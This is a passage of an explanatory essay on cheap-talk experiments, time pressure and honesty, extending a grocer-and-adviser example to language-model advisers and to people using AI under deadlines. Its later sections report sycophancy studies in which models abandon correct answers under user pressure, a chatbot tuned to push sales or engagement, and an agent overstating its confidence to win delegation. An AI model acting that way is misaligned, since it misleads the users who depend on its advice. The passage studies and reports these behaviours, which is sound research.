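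Cai and Wang attribute this to differences in how many steps ahead people think. Some advisers tell the truth, and some decision-makers believe whatever they hear. Other advisers exaggerate by the amount of the bias to exploit the believers, and other decision-makers subtract the bias to correct for the exaggeration. About three quarters of the participants fit categories like these. When a believer meets an exaggerator, or someone who subtracts the bias meets a truthful adviser, the information in the message is wasted.

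Overcommunication appears in many other experiments. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey the field and describe it as systematic, with only one exception, an experiment in which people traded information in a market. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that it persists when advisers write in their own words. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it among Taiwanese participants, but behaviour came closer to equilibrium when they reduced the number of states from five to three. This suggests that advisers overcommunicate partly because the best lie is hard to work out.

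Because people overcommunicate, a second round of talk adds less for the grocer. In theory, it helps most at a bias of 25 crates, where a single message conveys nothing and two rounds remove about 16 per cent of her loss. Cai and Wang didn't test this bias, but the messages in their experiment could remove 54 per cent of the variation at 20 crates and 15 per cent at 40, so the figure at 25 is presumably somewhere in between. A careful listener would then learn about as much from one ordinary person's message as from the two-round scheme, and perhaps a good deal more.

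At a bias of 20 crates, the decision-makers' actions reflected only 38 of the available 54 percentage points. By reading the first message correctly, they could have gained about as much as the most a second round can add in theory. A further question might still help them if it showed them what kind of adviser they had.

Letting advisers send imprecise messages can also help. The survey describes an experiment by Wood in which advisers could name one of five numbers or say, for instance, that the number was 1, 2 or 3. The imprecise messages improved the transmission of information. This fits the theory, in which an adviser is more willing to name a range than a point. Sending an imprecise message also takes no extra time.

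### Advisers with more practice

Relying on a single message is harder to justify if advisers become less honest with practice. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 games. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two advisers with privately known biases sent messages at the same time. They exaggerated more as they played, and communication gradually broke down.

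The decline is clearest in Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), *Mediated Talk*, an experiment with 456 students in Hong Kong. Each student kept the same role for 60 games against randomly chosen partners. Each game had two equally likely states. The table gives the adviser's payoff first.

| Decision-maker's action | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| L | 110, 120 | 80, 0 |
| C | 10, 0 | 10, 120 |
| R | 60, 100 | 130, 90 |

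A decision-maker with no information should choose R, which gives her 95 points on average. Both sides would gain if the adviser could reveal state s and have her choose L. But if she believed his reports, an adviser in state t would get 10 points by telling the truth, since she would choose C, and 80 by claiming s, since she would choose L. He would therefore lie, so direct talk conveys no information in equilibrium.

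In some sessions, Blume and colleagues passed the adviser's reports through a noisy channel. A report of t always arrived as t, but a report of s arrived as t half the time. A decision-maker who receives "t" thinks the state is s with probability 1/3, so her best action is R. An adviser in state t wants R most, so he can safely tell the truth. In state s, he gets L or R with equal probability. The decision-maker's expected payoff rises from 95 to 100, and the adviser's from 95 to 107.5.

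| | Adviser in state t reports t | Decision-maker chooses L in state s | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk, theory | 0% | 0% | 95 |
| Direct talk, first ten games | 39% | 42% | 84.7 |
| Direct talk, last ten games | 12% | 13% | 85.6 |
| Noisy channel, theory | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Noisy channel, first ten games | 79% | 37% | 90.0 |
| Noisy channel, last ten games | 75% | 35% | 90.4 |

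The theoretical figures for direct talk assume that advisers always say s, as Blume and colleagues predict. At first, direct talk conveyed about as much information on state s as the noisy channel did. By the end, direct talk conveyed almost none, while the noisy channel worked nearly as well as at the start. A decision-maker should therefore expect to learn more from an adviser who is new to the situation than from one who has faced it many times, such as a sales representative.

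Both groups of decision-makers did worse than if they had ignored the messages. But the noise raised their average payoff by 4.8 points in the last ten games, close to the predicted 5. Mistakes lowered their payoffs by about the same amount with and without the noise. The advisers gained only 4.9 points, not the predicted 12.5.

### Testing a second round

Nobody appears to have tested Krishna and Morgan's construction directly. Blume, Lai and Lim's survey found a particularly wide gap between theory and experiments on the design of conversations. In 2017 the only experiment they knew of that was relevant to this theory was their own, which relied on people's preference for telling the truth.

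Their noisy channel is the closest substitute for Krishna and Morgan's lottery. In both schemes, chance gives the adviser a reason to be honest that he wouldn't have in a predictable exchange. But a computer produced the noise for the students in Hong Kong, while the grocer and the representative would have to run their own lottery and then ignore anything said after its result required them to stop. Even with the computer, about 20 per cent of decision-makers seemed to treat the noisy channel as reliable. They chose C after receiving "t", although C can't be the best choice then, whatever the adviser does. A scheme with more steps would probably confuse more people.

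Some experiments compare a single message with a conversation. In *What makes communication informative?*, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal study a decision-maker choosing between two advisers. Both advisers know the quality of each, but she knows neither. She picked the better adviser more often than chance when she could chat with them, but not when each could send only one free-form message.

This is the best evidence here that two-way exchanges help people, but it isn't evidence for the mechanism in Krishna and Morgan. If each adviser only wants the decision-maker to pick him, then in theory she should learn nothing from either of them, as with the representative who earns the same commission on every load. The benefit therefore probably comes from something the theory leaves out, such as advisers' reluctance to lie in answer to a direct question or their inability to keep a lie consistent.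 The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more messages from the effect of being able to ask questions. A grocer with one representative has no rival adviser to check him against, so she might gain less.

Conversation can also help when both sides have private information. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues let buyers and sellers communicate, in writing or face to face, before making their bids. These pairs completed more of the worthwhile trades than pairs who could not communicate. Here too the treatments changed several things at once, because people who meet face to face also learn from each other's manner.

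*An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games* (Dong and Huang, 2026), registered in March 2026 and under way, is a cleaner comparison of one step with two. The plan is for 360 participants in six groups of 60. An adviser receives evidence from two urns and decides what to show a decision-maker, who then guesses the state. Some advisers can disclose after each draw, while others have the same urns but only one opportunity to disclose, which isolates the effect of the extra opportunity. In theory, early disclosure harms the adviser, so the extra opportunity should change nothing. The registration contains no results. Because the advisers can prove what they disclose, the experiment won't test whether a second round makes unproven claims more honest.

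A direct test of the grocer's two-round scheme would be difficult even if participants played it perfectly. At a bias of 0.25, the second round reduces her expected loss by 0.0136, but her loss varies by much more than that from game to game. An experiment comparing average losses would need about 500 independent decisions with one message and 500 with two rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At a bias of 0.1, the expected gain is only 0.0008, and the experiment would need about 30,000 decisions in each condition. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore not count against the theory, and a large improvement would have to come from something other than the lottery.

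The low stakes in these experiments are another reason for caution. Students in Hong Kong earned an average of about 15 US dollars for a 1.6-hour session. The noise was worth five points to a decision-maker, which came to about 60 cents over a session. People may not think hard about a scheme that offers so little, and an adviser may be more willing to lie for a real commission.

### Agreements in the last seconds

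The best-known experimental finding about deadlines comes from bargaining. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied several experiments in which two people had a few minutes to divide a prize. They negotiated anonymously through computers and got nothing if they failed to agree. Many of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

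Bargainers who settle late resemble the hiring committee of Damiano and colleagues, whose members stall before the deadline in case the other side gives way. If bargainers wait for the same reason, extending the deadline may mostly add time in which nobody concedes. But late agreement alone doesn't identify the cause, because people who enjoy haggling, or who take a long time to work out what is fair, would also settle late.

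A tighter deadline can also prevent agreement. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, found that more negotiations failed when the time limit was tight. Opening offers and concessions were much the same under different limits, and the bargainers didn't concede faster to make up for the lost time.

If the bargainers in these negotiations run out of time, both lose the prize, whereas the grocer can always place an order without the representative's help. The representative's delay therefore puts less pressure on her, and he may lose his influence if he holds back until one minute to five. The bargaining experiments are more relevant when an adviser has something to trade, such as a rival offer or a concession on price. Then she should not expect useful messages to be spread evenly over an hour of talk, and she should leave enough time to check the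 likely last offer.

### Lying in a hurry

A deadline might also change how honest the adviser is. The 2017 survey describes a study in which Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked advisers' eyes in a game much like Cai and Wang's. Around the time advisers sent a message, their pupils widened more if the lie was bigger, which could reflect guilt or mental effort. An adviser in a hurry should lie less if lying takes effort, but more if people have to restrain an impulse to cheat.

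*Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) gives evidence for the second view. Participants rolled a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and earned more for reporting a higher number. In the first experiment, they rolled three times but had to report the first roll. Those who had only 20 seconds reported higher numbers than those without a limit. In the second experiment, participants rolled once, and the hurried group had 8 seconds. This group again reported too many high numbers, while the other group's reports were close to what honest people would give.

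Capraro (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does the truth come naturally?* He used a game in which one person sends information to another and can gain by misleading them. Participants who had to decide within a few seconds were more honest than those who had to wait before deciding. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2019) repeated the comparison with 1,389 people in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* and found the same effect after removing some weaknesses of the earlier design. Both studies compare people who were forced to hurry with people who were forced to wait, so they don't show how either group would differ from people who could take as long as they liked.

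*Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered replications of the second die experiment, both with samples several times larger than the original. Neither found convincing evidence that time pressure increases cheating.

Part of the disagreement may come from who is harmed by the lie. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), by Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, combined the results of many experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition, through time pressure or other means. When the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, relying on intuition increased the odds of lying by about 46 per cent. If 40 per cent of people would otherwise lie, this raises the figure to about 49 per cent. When the lie harmed a particular person, relying on intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues warn that the results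 varied widely between experiments and that fewer experiments had a particular person as the victim.

An adviser has a particular client, so the second result and Capraro's experiments are closer to the grocer's case. Together they give the grocer no good reason to expect more lies just because time is short, and only a weak reason to expect fewer. A representative who thinks of her as one account among hundreds might behave more like the people with the dice.

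In all these experiments, the person who might lie is the one in a hurry, with only a few seconds to decide. The representative has had the sales figures all day and could have prepared his story before the call. The five o'clock deadline therefore limits the grocer's time to question him without rushing the representative himself. An experiment that hurried only the listener and let the adviser prepare for as long as he liked would be more useful to her.

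## What AI systems do over several turns

The grocer could also ask an AI system. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering page has a chatbot that has access to the sales figures from every shop in the district. The chatbot is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Researchers can repeat the same conversation with such a chatbot thousands of times, which they can't do with a sales representative.

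### A language model as the adviser

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's one-message game. Each model received the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one message. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12 (twelve crates). The decision-maker was a statistical program that had learned from the recorded messages which states usually led to which messages.

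In equilibrium, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 can reveal only which of two intervals contains the state. The models instead simply added the bias to the true state and reported the sum, so a model given 40 crates would typically report 52. The program could undo this by subtracting twelve. The adviser's median loss at this bias was 0.0163, which implies a loss of about 0.002 for the decision-maker, or a typical miss of four crates. In the best one-message equilibrium, the decision-maker would miss by 19 crates.

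The models therefore revealed far more than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full honesty, their messages scored 0.82 at this bias, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. Cai and Wang's human advisers exceeded the theory's prediction by only a few percentage points at middling biases. Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

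Some models could work out the equilibrium when the researchers told them how many intervals it has. With this hint, the four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. The other four almost never did. When the hint gave two intervals too many, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true intervals anyway, in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. The others may just have been fitting a well-known formula to whatever number they received.

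This isn't strong evidence that the models are honest, because vagueness only increased an adviser's loss. The program could decode any consistent code, so an adviser that revealed everything lost only b², whereas one that named intervals lost b² plus the variance remaining within them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make this point. The models also played each game only once, so they could not respond to a discount the way the representative does with the grocer.

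If the grocer knows the bias of such a system, she learns nearly everything from one message, and a second round adds almost nothing. If she doesn't know the bias and takes the number as accurate, she orders b crates too many, the same result as if she had let the system decide.

Nobody appears to have tested a language model as the adviser over several rounds before a single decision, or told it which round would be the last. In the closest experiments, all the parties act as well as talk. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) had pairs of models talk while they played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, sometimes with a known number of rounds. One of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, generally wrote longer messages when it was told the number of rounds, but a longer message isn't necessarily more informative or honest.

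*When Agents Lie* (2026) has a more useful design because it distinguishes a planned lie from a change of mind. Five models play ten rounds, and before each public announcement, every model privately records what it plans to announce and what it plans to do. These plans are then compared with what it announces and does. The same method would work for studying an adviser that knows which message is its last.

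A test of Krishna and Morgan's schemes would need special software. A jointly controlled lottery requires the user and the model to send their messages simultaneously, but in an ordinary chat they take turns. The software would have to withhold the user's message until the model had sent its own.

### The same facts, one at a time

So far the adviser has had all the facts. But a user often knows things the system needs, such as the date of the school fair, and may mention them one by one. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects the quality of the answer. They count a user's message and the model's reply as one turn.

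Researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests and cut each into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and each later message adds one fact. The six kinds of task included arithmetic, writing computer code, querying a database and summarising documents. The researchers tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with another language model playing the user and choosing which piece to reveal next.

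Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average drop was 39 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, a drop of only 28 per cent, but the detailed scores support 39 per cent.) The models kept 95 per cent of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop.

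The models mainly became less reliable. When a conversation went well, they did only 16 per cent worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. One reason is that models answer too early and then rely on what they have written. A model told only Jay's speed and his target might say three hours. The melting snow makes the correct answer five, but the model may still rely on its earlier answer when it learns about the snow.

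In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight pieces. Performance dropped even when the instructions were spread over only two turns, and the number of pieces made little difference. Only giving all the instructions at once avoided the drop.

Repeating the facts helps, but how much depends on the kind of deadline. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when given the full instruction at once and 59 when given it in pieces. A final message that restated everything raised the lower score to 77, while repeating all the earlier facts in every message raised it only to 65. Laban and colleagues consider the final summary unrealistic because a user seldom knows which message will be her last. A user with a fixed deadline does know this, unlike one facing a random cut-off.

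The drop persists in newer models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models and 627 instructions.

| Model | Drop when the instruction came in pieces (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 |

The two newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost the least. The results in the table can fairly be compared with each other, but not with those in the earlier paper, where GPT-4o's scores imply a drop of 28 points.

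Li and colleagues also tested how much of the drop comes from the model's own earlier replies. They replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks where answers were either right or wrong, this corrected 51 per cent of the failures but made 15 per cent of the successes fail. Across all tasks, the average score rose only from 55 to 58, so the earlier replies explain a small part of the drop. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found only a partial recovery in mathematics when the model no longer had access to its earlier replies.

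Two remedies suggest that the drop in performance over several turns isn't a fixed limit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to the interaction between user and model rather than to a lack of ability. They reduce it with a program that rewrites the user's scattered messages as one clear instruction. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models that had lost at least 31 per cent recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the gap after special training, though the smallest model became worse at single-turn tasks.

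*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and found that, when they answered from memory, their performance dropped by 17 per cent if the question came in pieces. The models answered better when they could search documents, but they still did worse if the question was split up.

Tests with natural follow-up questions show a similar decline, but they are weaker evidence because a follow-up may be harder than an opening question. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75 on the opening question and 59 on the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent by the second follow-up, but the scoring ignored evidence from earlier turns, which may have made some good answers look unsupported.

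### Asking the model again

In theory, an adviser who expects a second question can answer the first one differently. A grocer who doubts the chatbot's answer will probably say so, and a language model can then change its answer even if the grocer has added no new facts.

*CausalT5k* (2026) compares answers to 304 questions about cause and effect before and after the models came under pressure to change them.

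| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

Users of four of the five models would do better to keep the first answer. The exception is GPT-3.5, the oldest model, because it made many mistakes and corrected all of them when challenged.

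A user can still use the second answer to judge how far to trust the first. If GPT-5.2 repeats every wrong answer it fails to correct, its first answer is right 95 per cent of the time when the model keeps it and 58 per cent of the time when the model changes it. The user needs such figures for the model she is using, because they differ between models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes its answer, the first one is still right about 96 per cent of the time.

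Models also differ in why they change their answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversations with and without one line of disagreement from the user, about 760,000 times across eleven recent models. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15 per cent to at least 70 per cent under four of the six polite challenges, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any working, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

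The user's wording also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion with some confidence, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in either case. The effect was also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied from one attempt to the next. Users are most likely to press an adviser on these difficult questions, where they can learn little from a changed answer.

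Asking again rarely corrects a mistake unless the user adds information. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested small open models on factual questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same wrong answer twice to 81 questions. Asking further times corrected two of these answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected at least 75 per cent, but a user who needs advice could more realistically supply a sentence from a reference source. This corrected 67 to 76 per cent of such mistakes when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12 per cent by the main scoring method when it didn't.

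Unsupported disagreement did more harm than good in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). The two models gave up right answers 42 and 43 per cent of the time, and corrected wrong ones only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time. However, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist unsupported pressure may also make it worse at accepting good evidence.

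Models give in more often when the argument goes on longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a false belief and argues for it for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. Each conversation ended when the adviser asserted the false belief as a general truth. The table shows how often this had happened by a given turn, for 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype.

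| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 10 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include between two and eight questions that the model never answered correctly. The rates for the longest conversations may also be somewhat too high. Another language model judged each reply, and it agreed with a human checker 88 per cent of the time. Since a conversation ended at the first collapse, one reply wrongly judged as a collapse in 25 turns was enough to count against a model. Few people would argue for 25 turns, but the rates are high even after five.

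Some AI models give way less often under repeated challenges than after a single one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found this in two of the five models it tested, all of which can interpret images. One of the two, Grok-4.2-Reasoning, gave way in its reasoning 37 per cent of the time after a single challenge and 11 per cent of the time under repeated ones.

A model may be less likely to keep withholding an answer when a user suggests options over several turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) used medical questions for which the right response was to decline every option. When the user suggested the options one by one instead of all together, accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 16.8 for GPT-4o and 29.4 for Llama 3.1 70B.

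### Asking before answering

A system that lacks a fact could ask for it before answering. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave models ambiguous questions. The models often recognised the ambiguity when asked to judge it, but when given only the question, they overwhelmingly answered it directly. When also given relevant documents, they asked for clarification even less often.

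Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask questions either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a test of how well models ask questions. The test hides some of the facts that the answer depends on, reveals them only if the model asks, and keeps a list of the ones the model has missed.

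None of these tests sets a deadline, and a deadline changes when a question is worth asking. With several turns left, a model that guesses too early may never recover, as in the snowball problem. If only one turn is left, asking a question leaves the user with no answer, so the model would do better to cover both cases, for instance "40 crates if the school fair goes ahead, 25 if it doesn't". To decide whether to ask, the model would need to know how much time the user has.

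### What an AI adviser's bias is

The theory treats the bias b as a fixed distance that both sides know. An AI system's bias fits this description well only when it comes from the aims of the company that deploys it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention recommender systems that maximise engagement and sales assistants that maximise purchases. A wholesaler that tuned its chatbot to sell ten extra crates would give it exactly the same bias as the representative. The grocer might not know the size of that bias, though, and the wholesaler could change it overnight.

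A system tuned for engagement benefits from every extra turn, whatever the grocer finally orders, so it has an incentive to spread one answer over several messages. This differs from the models in earlier sections, where delay either hurts the adviser or makes no difference to him.

Eagerness to please, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to express as a fixed b. It probably arises in part because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Suppose the grocer says that she expects to sell m crates, and the chatbot puts weight w on pleasing her and 1 − w on the truth. The order it aims for is then

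θ + w(m − θ)

so its bias is w(m − θ). With m at 50 crates and w at 0.2, it aims for 74 crates when she can sell 80, and for 26 when she can sell 20. The bias changes direction with her error and disappears if her guess is right. She can also remove it by not revealing her guess, which is easier than anything she could do about the representative's commission.

Even this formula may not describe sycophancy well, because it assumes that the adviser cares about the action. In the conversations that Tang and colleagues simulated, nobody acted on the answers, yet the models still gave way. Where a model's reasoning was readable, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. Such reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model arrives at its reply, but the pattern suggests that training can penalise disagreement itself. If so, the model's messages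 are no longer cheap talk in the theory's sense. Unlike people's reluctance to lie, a penalty for disagreeing makes messages less informative, and each further objection from the user gives the model another chance to avoid the penalty by agreeing.

Developers can also give a system the wrong goal by accident, when they reward something easy to measure instead of what they want. Nobody may then know the size of the bias or even its direction, and it may differ from one subject to the next. The formulas for intervals and lotteries are of little use to a grocer who can't estimate b. She is in the same position as when she couldn't tell which kind of representative she had, and a limit on the order protects her better than a clever conversation.

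*The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that is paid whenever the user delegates a task to it. Like the representative who earns the same commission on every load, the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence. Its reputation limits this, since a user who catches it exaggerating will delegate less in future. The limit is weakest when the user needs help only once, as in many emergencies, unless other users can learn how the advice turned out.

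## People consulting AI against the clock

In most of the tests in the previous section, the user was a program, which reads every word and never runs short of time. A grocer who asks the wholesaler's chatbot at two minutes to five has to read the answer, decide whether to believe it and place her order before orders close. Researchers have studied how people use AI advice under this kind of pressure by giving them a time limit.

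### Advice before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked volunteers to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for which symptoms caused others and which medicine treated them. The best medicine scored 1, a workable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so anyone who always followed it would average 0.7.

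In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some of them saw a countdown for the session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, though nothing happened if they overran. One group had no AI, one saw the advice together with the puzzle, one had to answer first and could revise after seeing the advice, and a fourth got a random mixture. Over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed. The last column is approximate because it divides the average score by the average time.

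| | Score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance | Score per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 66% | 86 | – | 0.46 |
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 0.61 |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 0.60 |
| Timers, no AI | 51% | 44 | – | 0.70 |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% | 1.08 |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% | 0.83 |

With timers, accuracy fell by 15 points among people without AI, but by only 3 among people with it. Those who saw the advice first followed far more of the bad recommendations when hurried. They still did much better than people without AI, because most of the advice was good and they had little time to find the answer themselves.

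Under the timers, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and raised the score by 2 points, or about 9 points per extra minute. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance, so the true figure could be anything from a loss of about 10 points per extra minute to a gain of about 27.

Whether it is worth taking those 14 seconds to think first depends on what else the person could do with them. Someone with a queue of patients could use them on the next patient and gain about a quarter of a point, more than ten times the 0.02 gained by thinking first about the current one. A grocer with only one order to place loses nothing by writing down her own guess before reading the chatbot's answer, provided she finishes by five.

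Some people need the extra step more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by whether they often followed bad advice. Those who didn't scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI, while those who did scored no better than the AI alone. The difference is partly a matter of definition, but most of it remained when the researchers sorted people by their behaviour in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hurried people who got a mixture of advice, those who often followed bad advice scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first.

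In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. The timer did not significantly increase over-reliance when the advice came first. However, people who had worked against a timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, which made the shifts harder to compare. Users may therefore keep hurrying for a while after a deadline has passed.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't always take longer. *Who Goes First?* is a study of people reading X-rays who saw the AI's findings either beside the image or after giving their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that time spent did not differ between the two procedures in that study. They also warn that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay too little attention to good advice.

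In these experiments the AI gives advice only once, and that advice doesn't depend on what the person has answered. The comparison therefore measures the value of thinking before getting advice, but not the value of a second message from the adviser, such as the one in Krishna and Morgan's schemes.

### Which answer the clock protects

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) set separate limits on how long people had to form their own answer and to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of the time allowed for forming their own answer varied with the task.

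Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found the opposite when the AI's prediction came first. Their participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, agreed with the AI less often when they had more time. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a given answer and stop adjusting too soon.

They model anchoring as a mistake in weighing evidence. When someone chooses between two possibilities, such as brisk and slow sales, the odds she arrives at are

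odds = (prior odds)^γ × (odds from her own evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β

A perfect reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1, and an anchored one has β above 1. Suppose the grocer starts with even odds. Her own evidence makes slow sales three times as likely as brisk ones. The chatbot says "brisk", which it is twice as likely to say when sales will be brisk as when they will be slow. The correct odds of brisk sales are 1/3 × 2, a probability of 40 per cent. If β is 2, the odds become 1/3 × 4 and the probability rises to 57 per cent, so she places the large order even though the evidence as a whole favours slow sales.

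The two findings are consistent if people need time to move away from whichever answer they started with. A short deadline would then make the grocer more likely to keep her own guess if she made one before asking the chatbot, and the chatbot's answer if she didn't.

Evidence from pathologists fits this explanation less well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI advice. The study measured reliance as roughly how far they moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Reliance averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. At those averages, an expert whose own estimate was 40 per cent, with the AI's at 60, would settle on 49.6 without time pressure and 50.8 with it. Experts with more clinical experience relied on the AI less.

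*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same reliance figures, 0.49 and 0.55, from 560 estimates. It probably describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. It also reports that participants' average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, although they relied on the AI slightly more.

People also seem to miss more of a system's mistakes when they have only a few seconds to decide. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on this. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. People performed worse with less time, whether or not they had an automated aid, and those with the aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 12 or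 25 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and those with 12 seconds noticed fewer of the system's errors.

Salatino and colleagues' own experiment is less informative on this point. They had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it clearly wasn't and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. The type of case is the only factor that the paper reports as affecting these decisions. But participants felt less responsible when they had AI advice or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69 with AI advice, and from 73 to 71 when they had only 4 seconds. Salatino and colleagues take this as support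 for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance, but someone can feel less responsible for a decision without having followed the advice.

There is less research on longer deadlines. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they like. With 20 people in each condition, it can reliably detect only a very large difference. The experiment is also designed to check a new measure of reliance on AI, on the assumption that people with less time rely on AI more. A higher score in the one-hour group would therefore support the measure but would be weak evidence about deadlines.

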